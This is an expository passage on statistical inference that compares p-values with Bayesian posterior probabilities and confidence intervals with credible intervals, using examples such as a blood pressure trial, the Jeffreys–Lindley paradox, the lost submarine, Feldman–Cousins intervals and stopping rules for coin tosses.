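Suppose 100 people take a new blood pressure tablet for one month and a placebo for another. On average, their blood pressure is 1.96 points lower with the tablet. The difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the average has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 point, which statisticians call its standard error.

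If the researchers ask whether the tablet lowers or raises blood pressure, the p-value is 0.025, and a Bayesian can get almost the same number for the probability that the tablet raises it. If they ask whether the tablet has any effect, the p-value is 0.05, but a Bayesian who was undecided beforehand may now be 60% sure that it has none.

### Is the effect above or below zero?

Let θ be the tablet's true average effect, counting a reduction as positive. The one-sided null hypothesis is that θ is at most zero. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of this hypothesis exactly equals the p-value of 0.025, for the same reason as with the woman's two blood pressure readings. Other priors come close. For example, a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points gives 0.026.

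The American statistician John Pratt argued in 1965 that the p-value for a one-sided hypothesis is usually close to the probability that the hypothesis is true, unless the sample is small or the prior is jagged. *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (Casella and Berger, 1987) proves a more precise result for location parameters. If the errors are normal, no prior that is symmetric around a single peak at zero gives the null hypothesis a posterior probability below the p-value, but the posterior probability approaches the p-value as the prior becomes flatter. With some other error distributions, some of these priors give a posterior probability below the p-value.

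A lower limit can be far from the actual answer. Carl Morris showed this in a published comment on their article, with the example of a candidate in an election that is always close. Past results suggest a normal prior for his share of the vote, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Morris compared three polls with almost the same p-value.

| Voters for him | Share | One-sided p-value | Posterior probability that he is behind |
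|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.021 | 20.4% |
| 115 of 200 | 57.5% | 0.020 | 4.7% |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 52.3% | 0.021 | 2.4% |

Nobody expects his true share to be near 75%, so the smallest poll's result must be partly luck, whether he is actually ahead or behind. In the largest poll, the data outweigh the prior, and the two numbers nearly agree. *P-value* (2018) cites a proof that the numbers converge in this way for a wide range of models, provided the prior is continuous.

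The prior must also treat the two directions equally. Suppose a sceptic's prior is very wide but gives a 90% probability to the tablet raising blood pressure. After the same trial, she would still think there was about a 19% probability that it does.

### Is the effect exactly zero?

A continuous prior gives every single value a probability of zero, and no data can change that. To test a *point null*, the hypothesis that a parameter has one exact value, a Bayesian must put a lump of prior probability on that value. Suppose she gives θ = 0 a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half over a normal distribution around zero. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, use a distribution as wide as that of a single observation, which here means a standard deviation of 10 points. (James Berger, who wrote this article with Thomas Sellke, is not the Roger Berger who worked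 with George Casella.)

She then needs the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. The white ball doubled the odds of a rich urn, so its Bayes factor was 2.

For continuous data, the Bayes factor is a ratio of densities. Let σ be the standard deviation of one person's difference and n the number of people. If θ is zero, the average is normal around zero with variance σ²/n. If θ is not zero, the average is θ plus an error. Both are normal around zero, so the average is too, but its variance is σ² + σ²/n. If the observed average is z standard errors from zero, dividing the density under the null hypothesis by the density under the alternative gives

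B = √(1 + n) × exp(−z² / (2(1 + 1/n)))

For the tablet, n is 100 and z is 1.96. The density at the observed average is 0.058 if the effect is zero and 0.039 if it is not, so the Bayes factor is 1.5 in favour of zero effect. Prior odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 2, which makes the probability of zero effect 60%. The tablet has about a 39% probability of lowering blood pressure and about a 1% probability of raising it.

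An average 1.96 standard errors from zero is fairly surprising if the tablet does nothing. But it is even more surprising under this alternative, which assigns a 69% probability to effects of more than 4 points in either direction. The p-value does not depend on how well the alternative explains the data.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The table shows what happens if larger trials give the same p-value.

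| People | Average reduction | Two-sided p-value | Bayes factor for zero effect | Posterior probability of zero effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.20 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.196 | 0.05 | 14.7 | 94% |

With 10,000 people, a frequentist testing at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis of no effect, while the Bayesian is 94% sure that the hypothesis is true.

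The gap widens because the standard error shrinks as the trial grows. If the effect is zero, the average in a large trial should be very close to zero, so the density near zero rises in proportion to √n. Under the alternative, the density near zero stays at about 0.04, because the probability is spread over the same wide range of effects however many people take part. Making the trial a hundred times larger therefore raises the Bayes factor about tenfold.

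According to Shafer (1982), Harold Jeffreys first studied this disagreement in 1939, and Dennis Lindley was the first to call it a paradox. In *A Statistical Paradox*, Lindley (1957) proved that it can arise with any prior probability of the null hypothesis above zero, not just 50%. However small that prior is, at some sample size a result can be significant at the 5% level and still leave the null hypothesis 95% probable.

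One of Lindley's examples was an experiment on telepathy, in which a person without telepathy guesses correctly one time in five. Suppose the prior probability of no telepathy is 1/2, and the other half is spread evenly over all success rates. By Lindley's formula, 15 correct guesses out of 48 (31%), which is just about significant at the 5% level, leave the probability of no telepathy at 50%. About 3,300 out of 16,000 (only 20.6%) are equally significant but raise it to 95%.

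A Bayesian can still detect real effects in a large trial. If the tablet lowered blood pressure by one point, a trial of 10,000 people would give an average about 10 standard errors from zero, and both methods would overwhelmingly reject zero. A p-value of 0.05 from such a large trial is strange because an effect of any useful size would almost never produce one. If the effect is exactly zero, a test at the 5% level rejects zero in 5% of trials, however large they are, while the Bayesian's probability that the effect is zero tends towards 1 as the trials get larger.

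### How low can the probability go?

These results depend heavily on the choice of alternative. In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage considered the alternative least favourable to the null hypothesis, which puts all of its prior probability on the value that best fits the data, here 1.96 points. The Bayes factor is then exp(−z²/2), or 0.146. With even prior odds, this gives the null hypothesis a posterior probability of 12.8%, the lowest that any alternative can produce. Nobody could honestly hold this prior before the trial, because choosing it requires knowing the result.

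Berger and Sellke calculated the lowest posterior probability of the null hypothesis under more reasonable restrictions, again with even prior odds. The last row gives an approximation that needs only the p-value.

| Prior for the effect if it is not zero | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 12.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Symmetric around zero | 22.7% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Symmetric with a single peak at zero | 29.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
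| Normal around zero | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.4% |
| −e p log p formula | 28.9% | 11.1% | 1.8% |

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger derived the formula in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (2001), although Vladimir Vovk had already proposed it in 1993, as *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Hypothesis* (2022) notes. It treats the p-value itself as the data. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1. If it is false, small p-values should be more common. A simple family of densities with this property is

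f(p) = ξ p^(ξ−1), for ξ between 0 and 1

A smaller ξ concentrates more of the p-values near zero. To give the alternative its best chance, we choose the ξ that makes the observed p-value most likely, which is ξ = −1/log p, using natural logarithms. Since p^ξ is then 1/e, the density is 1/(−e p log p). The Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is therefore at least

B = −e p log p, for p below 1/e

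With p = 0.05, the best ξ is 0.33, the density is 2.46 and the Bayes factor is 1/2.46 = 0.407. Prior odds of 1 to 1 become 0.407 to 1, which gives the null hypothesis a probability of 28.9%.

Sellke and colleagues show that the same limit holds for a much larger family of alternatives, but not for every alternative, as the table's first two rows show. The limit depends only on the p-value, so, as *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out, it stays the same as the sample grows, unlike a real Bayes factor. The 29% is therefore a lower bound under reasonable alternatives, not an estimate. In the tablet trial with 10,000 people, the actual posterior was 94%.

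A frequentist can check by counting that a p-value is not generally the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose half the drugs in a long series of trials do nothing. Of these useless drugs, 1% will get a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. Sellke and colleagues calculate that at most about 3.7% of the effective drugs will, and only if their effects are all about two standard errors in size. So at least about one in five drugs with p-values in this range is useless. If the effective drugs instead have effects of four standard errors, most get a much smaller p-value and only about 0.5% fall in this range, so about two-thirds of the drugs in it are useless.

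If we instead count every p-value below 0.05, we include 5% of the useless drugs but possibly nearly all of the effective ones, so useless drugs could make up as little as 4.8% of those counted. Berger and Sellke think this explains most of the discrepancy. A p-value of 0.049 is the probability of a range of results that includes much stronger ones, but the researcher knows her result was at the weakest end of that range.

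### Is the lump of prior probability reasonable?

Casella and Berger objected mainly to putting a lump of prior probability on zero. If someone gives a probability of 1/2 to θ being at most zero, putting that whole half on zero itself favours the null hypothesis as much as possible after a positive result, because zero is the value in the null hypothesis closest to the data. They therefore denied that a 50–50 prior of this kind is impartial. In another comment, Stephen Vardeman wrote that scientists asked to draw their beliefs about a physical constant would not draw a spike. A 2016 blog post, *p values overstate the evidence against the null legit or fallacious*, says that significance testers rightly object to priors that can count highly significant results as evidence *for* the null hypothesis.

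Putting a lump of prior probability on a point null is sometimes justified. In Lindley's example from genetics, genes on different chromosomes are inherited independently, so the parameter that measures their linkage is exactly 1/2. In a species with ten chromosomes of similar length, two genes chosen at random have about a 90% chance of being on different ones. In particle physics, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), a point null is often a useful approximation to a prior tightly concentrated around one value. Berger and Sellke made a similar argument about medicine, where many people seriously believe that vitamin C has little or no effect on colds.

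For treatments, "no effect" usually means a negligible effect. An effect of exactly zero can stand in for a small range of effects around zero only if that range is narrow compared with the standard error. Sellke and colleagues' rule is that the range should extend less than a quarter of a standard error on either side. For the tablet, this limit is 0.25 points with 100 people but 0.025 points with 10,000. Doctors would consider an effect of 0.025 points negligible, so exactly zero is not an adequate stand-in with 10,000 people.

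In the trial of 10,000 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.39 points. With a flat prior and no lump of probability at exactly zero, the posterior probability that the effect is smaller than half a point is 99.9%. Researchers can therefore doubt that the effect is exactly zero while being almost certain that it is too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) warns that a Bayes factor favouring exactly zero does not by itself show that an effect is negligible, and describes interval Bayes factors, which address this directly.

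Giving the null hypothesis a smaller lump of prior probability does not make the p-value the probability that the hypothesis is true. For a p-value of 0.05 from 100 people to match the Bayesian's posterior, she would have to start with a probability of only 3.4% that the tablet has no effect. With the same prior and the same p-value from 10,000 people, her posterior would be 34%. She can avoid the paradox only by removing the lump altogether, but then she is no longer testing whether the effect is exactly zero.

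Yin and Shi (2020), in *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability*, treat a two-sided test as two one-sided tests in opposite directions. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the tablet raises blood pressure is 0.025, and doubling it gives the two-sided p-value of 0.05. This gives the p-value a clear Bayesian meaning, but only about the direction of the effect, so a geneticist cannot use it to find the probability that two genes are unlinked.

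### Does the result depend on the width of the prior?

The Bayesian chose a standard deviation of 10 points for the effect, if there is one. With 100 people and a p-value of 0.05, other choices give very different answers:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior probability of zero effect |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 32% |
| 5 points | 45% |
| 10 points | 60% |
| 100 points | 94% |
| 1,000 points | 99% |

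The Bayes factor switches from favouring an effect to favouring none when the standard deviation is between 6 and 7 points. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) argues that such a switch is unavoidable and that Bayes factors are therefore less suitable as a default measure of evidence than some have claimed. A researcher who reports a Bayes factor should at least state the prior's width and how the result changes with other widths.

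As the prior widens without limit, the probability of zero effect tends to 1, whatever the data. *The Bayesian Way* calls this Bartlett's paradox. The flat prior that made confidence and credible intervals agree exactly is therefore useless for testing a point null. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) treats this as a problem within Bayesian statistics, separate from the dispute with frequentists.

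This is a serious objection to treating 60% or 94% as determined by the data alone. But it does not justify reading the p-value as the probability of zero effect, because even the width that makes that probability lowest, about 1.7 points, leaves it at 32%.

### Should the significance level fall as the sample grows?

The paradox depends on the p-value staying at 0.05 while the sample grows. Lindley pointed out that Neyman and Pearson's theory does not require a fixed significance level, and a frequentist has good reasons to lower it. Suppose researchers want to know whether the tablet has no effect or lowers blood pressure by a full point. With 10,000 people, they could reject zero whenever the average change is more than half a point, or five standard errors, in either direction. They would then reject a true zero, or miss a one-point effect, less than once in a million trials. Keeping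 the type I error rate at 5% would produce far more false alarms and detect almost no more real effects.

The Bayes factor gives a similar rule. Setting it to 1 shows how small a p-value must be before the data count against zero at all:

z² = (1 + 1/n) × log(1 + n)

If the prior has the same spread as a single observation, the p-value must be below 0.031 for 100 people, or below 0.0024 for 10,000, before the data lower the probability that the effect is zero from its starting value of 50%. Lowering that probability to 5% takes a p-value of about 0.0011 for 100 people and 0.0001 for 10,000. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) treats the paradox as a consequence of this logarithmic dependence on sample size, not a fault in either approach. *Converting P-Values in Adaptive Robust Lower Bounds of Posterior Probabilities* (2017) uses a similar calculation to lower the significance level as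 the sample grows, so that the Bayes factor stays roughly constant.

Lowering the significance level removes the most extreme conflicts, in which a frequentist firmly rejects a hypothesis that a Bayesian considers very probable. The statistician I. J. Good suggested a simpler adjustment, which multiplies each p-value by √n/10 to give its equivalent for a sample of 100, and caps the result at 1/2. A p-value of 0.05 from 10,000 people becomes 0.5, which is far from significant. But a p-value of 0.05 from 100 people stays at 0.05, even though the Bayesian in that trial gave the tablet a 60% probability of having no effect.

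## Does a 95% procedure justify 95% belief in the interval at hand?

Neyman denied that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the parameter once the data are in. Many people find this hard to accept. They reason that if a procedure captures the true value 95% of the time, someone who knows only that an interval came from that procedure should be 95% sure that the interval contains the true value.

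The argument works if she knows nothing else. Suppose 100 laboratories each seal a confidence interval in an envelope, and 95 of the intervals are right. If she picks an envelope at random and leaves it closed, it is sensible for her to be 95% confident that its interval is right. Once she opens it, she knows the limits and perhaps the data behind them, and these can give her reason to be more or less confident.

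### The Principal Principle

Philosophers use the name *direct inference* for the step from a frequency in a group to a credence about one member. A doctor makes this step when she knows only that 95% of patients survive an operation and is therefore 95% confident that the next one will. The American philosopher David Lewis stated a closely related rule about chances in 1980, the *Principal Principle*. If A is an event and E is whatever else a person knows,

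credence(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

as long as E tells her nothing about A except through its chance. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 1/2 in heads before the toss, but not after a friend has told her the result.

Before an experiment, a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the parameter, so the principle applies. Afterwards, E includes the data. The blog post *Confidence, Calibration, and the Belief You Can't Escape* points out that the natural argument now assumes that this interval is typical of those the procedure produces, an assumption frequentist theory doesn't supply.

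A procedure's coverage does not always justify the same degree of belief in the interval it produces. Consider a procedure that takes two measurements and reports the whole number line if the first is larger and an empty interval if the second is. It has 50% coverage, but anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether the interval contains the true value. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) use this example in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* to argue against what they call the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". Nobody would use this procedure, but more sensible ones can fail in a similar way.

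### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues adapt their main example from the older statistical literature. A submarine 10 metres long has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to it. Two bubbles rise straight to the surface from random points along the hull, all equally likely.

One statistician suggests using the interval between the two bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so they come from opposite sides half the time. The interval therefore has 50% coverage, wherever the submarine is.

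But the rescuers can also see how far apart the bubbles are. Each side of the hull is only 5 metres long, so bubbles more than 5 metres apart must have come from opposite sides, and the interval is certain to contain the hatch. If the gap is d metres, with d less than 5, the left-hand bubble is equally likely to have come from anywhere in the first 10 − d metres of the hull. The hatch lies between the bubbles only if the left-hand one came from the last d metres before the hatch. So, at this gap,

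coverage = d / (10 − d)

The probability that the interval is right is 67% for a gap of 4 metres, 25% for 2 metres and 5% for half a metre. The gap is more than 5 metres a quarter of the time, and then the interval is always right. In the other three-quarters of cases, it is right a third of the time, so overall coverage is 50%.

The table compares this interval with three others that Morey and colleagues discuss, all with 50% coverage overall. Each percentage is an interval's coverage among pairs of bubbles with the same gap between them.

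| Procedure | Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 m | Coverage | Bubbles at 0.5 and 9.5 m | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the bubbles | 1 to 1.5 | 5% | 0.5 to 9.5 | 100% |
| Most powerful | 1 to 1.5 | 5% | 4.5 to 5.5 | 100% |
| Midpoint ± 1.46 m | −0.2 to 2.7 | 31% | 3.5 to 6.5 | 100% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | −1.1 to 3.6 | 50% | 4.75 to 5.25 | 50% |

The most powerful procedure is the same as the first, except that it cuts off impossible locations when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. The Bayesian with a flat prior takes all the locations within 5 metres of both bubbles, where the hatch could be, and reports the middle half of that range. Her interval is wide when the bubbles are close together and she knows little, and narrow when they are far apart.

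With bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres, the intervals are nested. If each had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, the hatch would have zero probability of being inside the widest interval but outside the narrowest, though it could easily be there. Neyman himself used nested intervals to show that this reading of confidence leads to contradictions.

Neyman judged procedures with the same coverage by how rarely they include false values. By this standard, the most powerful procedure is the best of the four, and the third is better than the Bayesian one. Yet the most powerful procedure gives the same interval, 1 to 1.5 metres, for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres as for bubbles at −3.5 and 6. The hatch is very unlikely to be inside that interval in the first case and certain to be inside it in the second.

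### A precise and an imprecise instrument

*Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) describes someone who reports her weight using one of two scales. Half the time she uses a scale that is always right, and half the time she uses one that is right with probability 1/2, so overall she is right 75% of the time. But if she knows she just used the less reliable scale, it would be odd for her to claim 75% for this reading.

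The original example, in Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), shows that Neyman and Pearson's theory can recommend something like this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a researcher weighs a parcel on a kitchen scale, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 grams, or on a laboratory balance, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 grams. She wants to test, with a type I error rate of 5%, whether the parcel has exactly its stated weight or is 10 grams too heavy.

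The obvious test rejects the stated weight if the measured excess is more than 1.64 standard deviations for the instrument she used, which is 16.4 grams on the kitchen scale or 0.164 grams on the balance. Suppose she instead rejects it above 12.8 grams on the kitchen scale and 0.5 grams on the balance. The error rate is then 10% with the kitchen scale and almost zero with the balance, so it still averages 5%, but her overall chance of detecting a parcel that is 10 grams too heavy rises from 63% to 69%.

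Suppose she gets an excess of 14 grams on the kitchen scale. This is significant at the 5% level under the second test only because she might have used the balance instead. Cox accepted the test for someone who only wants a rule with good long-run properties, though he doubted that these were sensible properties to want. But he considered it "surely no good" for someone who wants to know what she can learn from the data she has. She should calculate as if she had planned to use the kitchen scale all along.

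The choice of instrument is what Fisher called an *ancillary statistic*, a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on the parameter. Such a statistic can show how precise the data are, but by itself it gives no information about the parameter's value. The gap between the bubbles is another. If a frequentist requires 50% coverage separately at every gap and centres her interval between the bubbles, she gets the Bayesian's interval without using a prior.

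### Relevant subsets

In 1956 Fisher introduced the term "recognizable subset" for a class of cases in which a probability differs from its value in the whole group. *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences* (Buehler, 1959) turned this idea into a betting game, which *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) describes using two players, Peter and Paula. Peter announces 95% confidence intervals and offers odds of 19 to 1 that each contains the parameter. Paula sees the same data and knows no more about the parameter than he does, but she can choose which bets to take. If she can find a class of results on which she wins in the long run whatever the parameter's value, Peter's odds are wrong for that class.

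Let γ be the stated coverage and C(X) the interval for data X. A class of results R is a *relevant subset* if there is some fixed margin c above zero for which either

P(θ in C(X) | X in R, θ) ≥ γ + c for every θ

or

P(θ in C(X) | X in R, θ) ≤ γ − c for every θ

If the coverage is always above γ or always below it, but the difference can be arbitrarily small, the class is only semirelevant.

Most classes of results are not relevant subsets. Among blood pressure intervals computed from averages above 130, about 97% contain the woman's usual blood pressure if it is 138, but none do if it is 100. Paula doesn't know which is true, so she can't tell whether to bet for or against the interval. In the submarine example, results with bubbles less than a metre apart do form a relevant subset, because coverage is far below 50% wherever the hatch is.

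Credible intervals from a prior with a finite total have no relevant or even semirelevant subsets. This follows from the averaging rule in the wells example. If every interval has a 95% posterior probability, coverage within any class of results must average 95%, weighted by how often each parameter value produces such results. So coverage within the class cannot be above 95% for every parameter value, or below 95% for every one.

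The rule can fail for priors with an infinite total, and most exact matches between confidence and credible intervals depend on such priors. The t-interval, for example, exactly equals a credible interval from such a prior but still has a relevant subset. When the sample mean is close enough to zero compared with the sample's standard deviation, the interval's coverage is above the stated level by a fixed margin, whatever the true mean and spread. Fisher wrote that nobody could recognize a subset of cases in which the t-interval's probability would be different, but according to Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen found one in 1963 for a special case, and Lawrence Brown generalized their result in 1967.

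This subset is fairly harmless, since within it the interval contains the true value more often than stated. Robinson proved in 1976 that the t-interval has no relevant subset in which its coverage is too low. He concluded that requiring a procedure to have no such subsets was about the right standard.

Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, argue that the confidence level can apply to the observed interval when no relevant subset exists. In their example of relevant subsets, θ is a whole number, and each of two measurements is equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1. The interval from the smaller measurement to the larger has 7/9 coverage, but it contains θ every time the measurements differ and only a third of the time when they are equal.

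Suppose both measurements are 3, and someone still prices a ticket on the interval at 7/9 of a dollar, or 78 cents. She is coherent by de Finetti's standard if she also prices the opposite ticket at 22 cents. But if other people trade the same ticket at 33 cents, a bookmaker can buy it from them and sell it to her for a guaranteed profit of about 44 cents. Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, nobody can exploit a relevant subset in this way if the confidence level is based on all the information in the data.

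This makes the natural argument much more plausible but doesn't prove it. The market price is 33 cents only because the traders already treat a coverage of one-third as the probability that this interval contains θ. They would choose another price if they had good reason to expect θ to be 3.

The blood pressure interval shows the same limitation. Robinson proved that an interval of this type, a measurement of a location parameter plus or minus a fixed margin, has no semirelevant subsets. But if the woman's two readings average 170, the 95% confidence interval is 161.7 to 178.3, and a doctor with the original prior, centred on 120, will give it a probability of only about 75%. So 95% coverage justifies 95% belief only if neither the data nor anything else the person knows gives a better estimate.

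### When the parameter has a limit

Measurement error can produce a negative value for a particle's mass, even though the mass itself cannot be negative. Suppose a physicist's measurements have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and her 95% upper limit for the mass is the measured value plus 1.64. If she measures −2, the limit is −0.36. No possible mass is that low, so the confidence interval is empty. The procedure still has exactly 95% coverage for every possible mass, but she knows that this interval does not contain the true mass.

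Paula would win every bet against such intervals. Cousins shows that less extreme results are also a problem. The limit is right at most 90% of the time among measurements below zero, whatever the mass is, and at most 93.4% of the time among measurements below 0.7.

One repair is to report a limit of zero instead of an empty interval. Coverage is then 100% if the mass is exactly zero, so no class of results can have coverage below 95% for every possible mass, and none meets the formal definition of a harmful relevant subset. Cousins is not reassured, because the limits remain just as unreliable for every other mass.

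Psychologists can run into the same problem. Morey and colleagues consider an experiment with three groups of ten people. The parameter is the proportion of the variation in scores that differences between the groups explain. If the group averages are very similar, a published method gives a 68% confidence interval of 0 to 0.01. Thirty people are too few for an estimate that precise, and the 68% credible interval from a standard prior is much wider. If the averages were slightly more similar, the confidence interval would contain only zero.

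### The Feldman–Cousins construction

Physicists looking for a rare signal usually count some background events as well. Suppose they expect 3 background events on average and observe none. Without background, the 90% upper limit after a count of zero was 2.30 events. That limit now applies to signal and background together, so subtracting 3 leaves an upper limit of −0.70 for the signal, and the interval is again empty.

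Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, solve this within Neyman's theory. Neyman's method chooses a set of likely results for each parameter value, as with the colours for each nitrate level, but leaves open which results to choose. For a signal of μ events and an expected background of b, they rank each possible count n by

R = P(n | μ) / P(n | μ_best), where μ_best = max(0, n − b)

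Here μ_best is the possible signal that makes the count most probable. They add counts in order of R until the total probability reaches at least 90%. The table lists the counts in that order for a signal of 0.5 and a background of 3.

| Count added | Best possible signal | Probability at that signal | Probability if μ = 0.5 | R | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 19.5% | 18.9% | 0.97 | 18.9% |
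| 3 | 0 | 22.4% | 21.6% | 0.96 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 22.4% | 18.5% | 0.83 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 17.5% | 13.2% | 0.75 | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 14.9% | 10.6% | 0.71 | 82.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.61 | 85.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 16.1% | 7.7% | 0.48 | 93.5% |

A count of zero is improbable if the signal is 0.5, but it is not much more probable under any other possible signal. The set of counts for 0.5 therefore includes zero, so the confidence interval after a count of zero includes 0.5. The interval can never be empty, because every count has a ratio of 1, the highest possible, at the signal that fits it best. After a count of zero with a background of 3, the 90% interval runs from 0 to 1.08.

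Some physicists report an upper limit if their result is weak and a two-sided interval if it is strong. Feldman and Cousins show that choosing this way after seeing the data can lower the coverage of intervals labeled 90% to 85%. Their method switches between the two forms automatically and keeps at least the stated coverage.

However, these intervals don't measure belief. If two experiments both observe no events, the one with no expected background gets an upper limit of 2.44 and the one with an expected background of 3 gets 1.08. The noisier experiment therefore appears more informative. A Bayesian with a flat prior gives both a limit of 2.30, because a count of zero means there was no background this time, however much the physicists expected. She would give the interval from 0 to 1.08 a probability of only 66%.

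Feldman and Cousins reply that the objection comes from misreading a confidence interval as a statement about how probable each signal is. They suggest that physicists who see fewer events than the expected background should also report the experiment's sensitivity, which is the average limit it would give if there were no signal. For example, with 2 events and an expected background of 3.5, the 90% limit is 2.7 but the sensitivity is 4.6.

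If a parameter has limits on both sides, it may be impossible for an interval to have both the stated coverage and the stated posterior probability. Suppose a room's temperature is known to be between 19 and 21 degrees, and a thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. In *On the discrepancy between Bayes credibility and frequentist probability of coverage*, Bahamyirou and Marchand prove that, for a large class of priors and credible intervals, intervals that always have 95% posterior probability have coverage of 84% or less at some temperature. They also prove that a large class of 95% confidence intervals sometimes include the whole range from 19 to 21, which is certain to contain the temperature.

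### What can a frequentist reply?

One reply, following Cox, is to calculate coverage only among results that are like the actual one in the relevant way. This works for the submarine and the two scales. But the physicist with one measurement of a mass has no ancillary statistic to use, and Casella points out that no general method exists for choosing the right class. The statistician Debabrata Basu gave an example in which an ancillary statistic leads to a class that he called "totally unacceptable".

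Conditioning on every detail of the data makes the class too narrow, because an interval based on exactly these data is either always right or always wrong, depending on the unknown parameter. Buehler also noticed that one result can belong to two overlapping classes, with coverage above the stated level in one and below it in the other. The reference class problem therefore arises for intervals as it does for patients.

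A frequentist can also look for a better procedure, as Feldman and Cousins did. Casella gives a way to check one. Under some technical conditions, a 95% confidence procedure has no relevant subset with low coverage if some prior, possibly with an infinite total, gives each of the procedure's intervals a posterior probability of at least 95%. The submarine interval of 1 to 1.5 metres would fail this kind of check.

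Morey and colleagues go further and advise researchers to use a confidence interval only if it equals a credible interval under some reasonable prior, and to report that prior. They add that anyone who accepts this might as well use Bayesian methods throughout. That doesn't quite follow, because a frequentist can use a prior to check a procedure and still value the procedure's coverage as protection against a wrong prior.

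The last reply is that coverage was never meant to guide belief. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, wrote that Fisher committed a "conceptual fallacy" in trying to get a probability distribution for the parameter. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends frequentist methods, wrote in 1981 that people want confidence intervals to measure belief in a specific interval, but that confidence intervals cannot legitimately do this.

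This position is consistent, and the submarine is not a counterexample to it, since the interval between the bubbles does contain the hatch 50% of the time. But it doesn't help the rescuers decide how far to trust the interval they have. It isn't the best policy even for someone who cares only about the long run. A rescue service that kept records of many searches would find that when the bubbles were half a metre apart, the hatch was between them only 5% of the time, and it would be foolish to ignore this when deciding where to drop the line.

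## Does the agreement survive when the data decide when to stop?

A researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. She wants to know whether the coin favours heads, but her p-value depends on why she stopped. If she planned to toss the coin 12 times, the one-sided p-value is 0.073. If she planned to stop at the third tail, it is 0.033. A Bayesian gets the same posterior either way, so that posterior can match at most one of these p-values.

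A p-value includes the probability of results more extreme than the one observed, and which results those are depends on the plan for when to stop. If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the results more extreme than the observed 9 heads are 10, 11 and 12 heads. A fair coin gives at least 9 heads in 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is about 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the more extreme results are those in which the third tail comes after the 12th toss. The third tail comes on the 12th toss or later if the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails. This happens in 67 of 2,048 sequences, so the p-value is about 0.033.

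| Plan | Probability of 9 heads and 3 tails | One-sided p-value | Posterior probability that heads is not favoured (flat prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 12 times | 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³ | 0.073 | 4.6% |
| Stop at the third tail | 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³ | 0.033 | 4.6% |

Here θ is the probability of heads. The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orders of the tosses under the first and second plans. The second plan allows fewer orders because the last toss has to be a tail. Neither number depends on θ, so each cancels when Bayes' theorem is applied.

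A Bayesian can still match either p-value by choosing the right prior. A Beta(0, 1) prior gives 7.3%, and Beta(0, 0) gives 3.3%. But the matching prior then depends on when the researcher planned to stop. Jeffreys' prior also depends on the plan, because it uses the Fisher information of the whole experiment. It gives 3.9% for the 12-toss plan and 2.5% for the third-tail plan. Only Bayesians who choose their priors without regard to the plan get the same answer for both.

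### The likelihood principle

The *likelihood principle* is the claim that all the evidence the data give about a parameter is in the likelihood. It implies that two results give the same evidence about θ if their likelihoods differ only in a constant multiplier, such as 220 versus 55. P-values violate the principle, and *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (Peña and Berger, 2017) points out that some objective Bayesian priors do too.

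In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that two ideas many frequentists already accepted, conditionality and sufficiency, together imply the likelihood principle. Under conditionality, which Cox's two scales illustrate, if chance decides which experiment a researcher runs, only the experiment she actually ran matters. Under sufficiency, two results of the same experiment are equally good evidence if they differ only in a detail that carries no information about the parameter.

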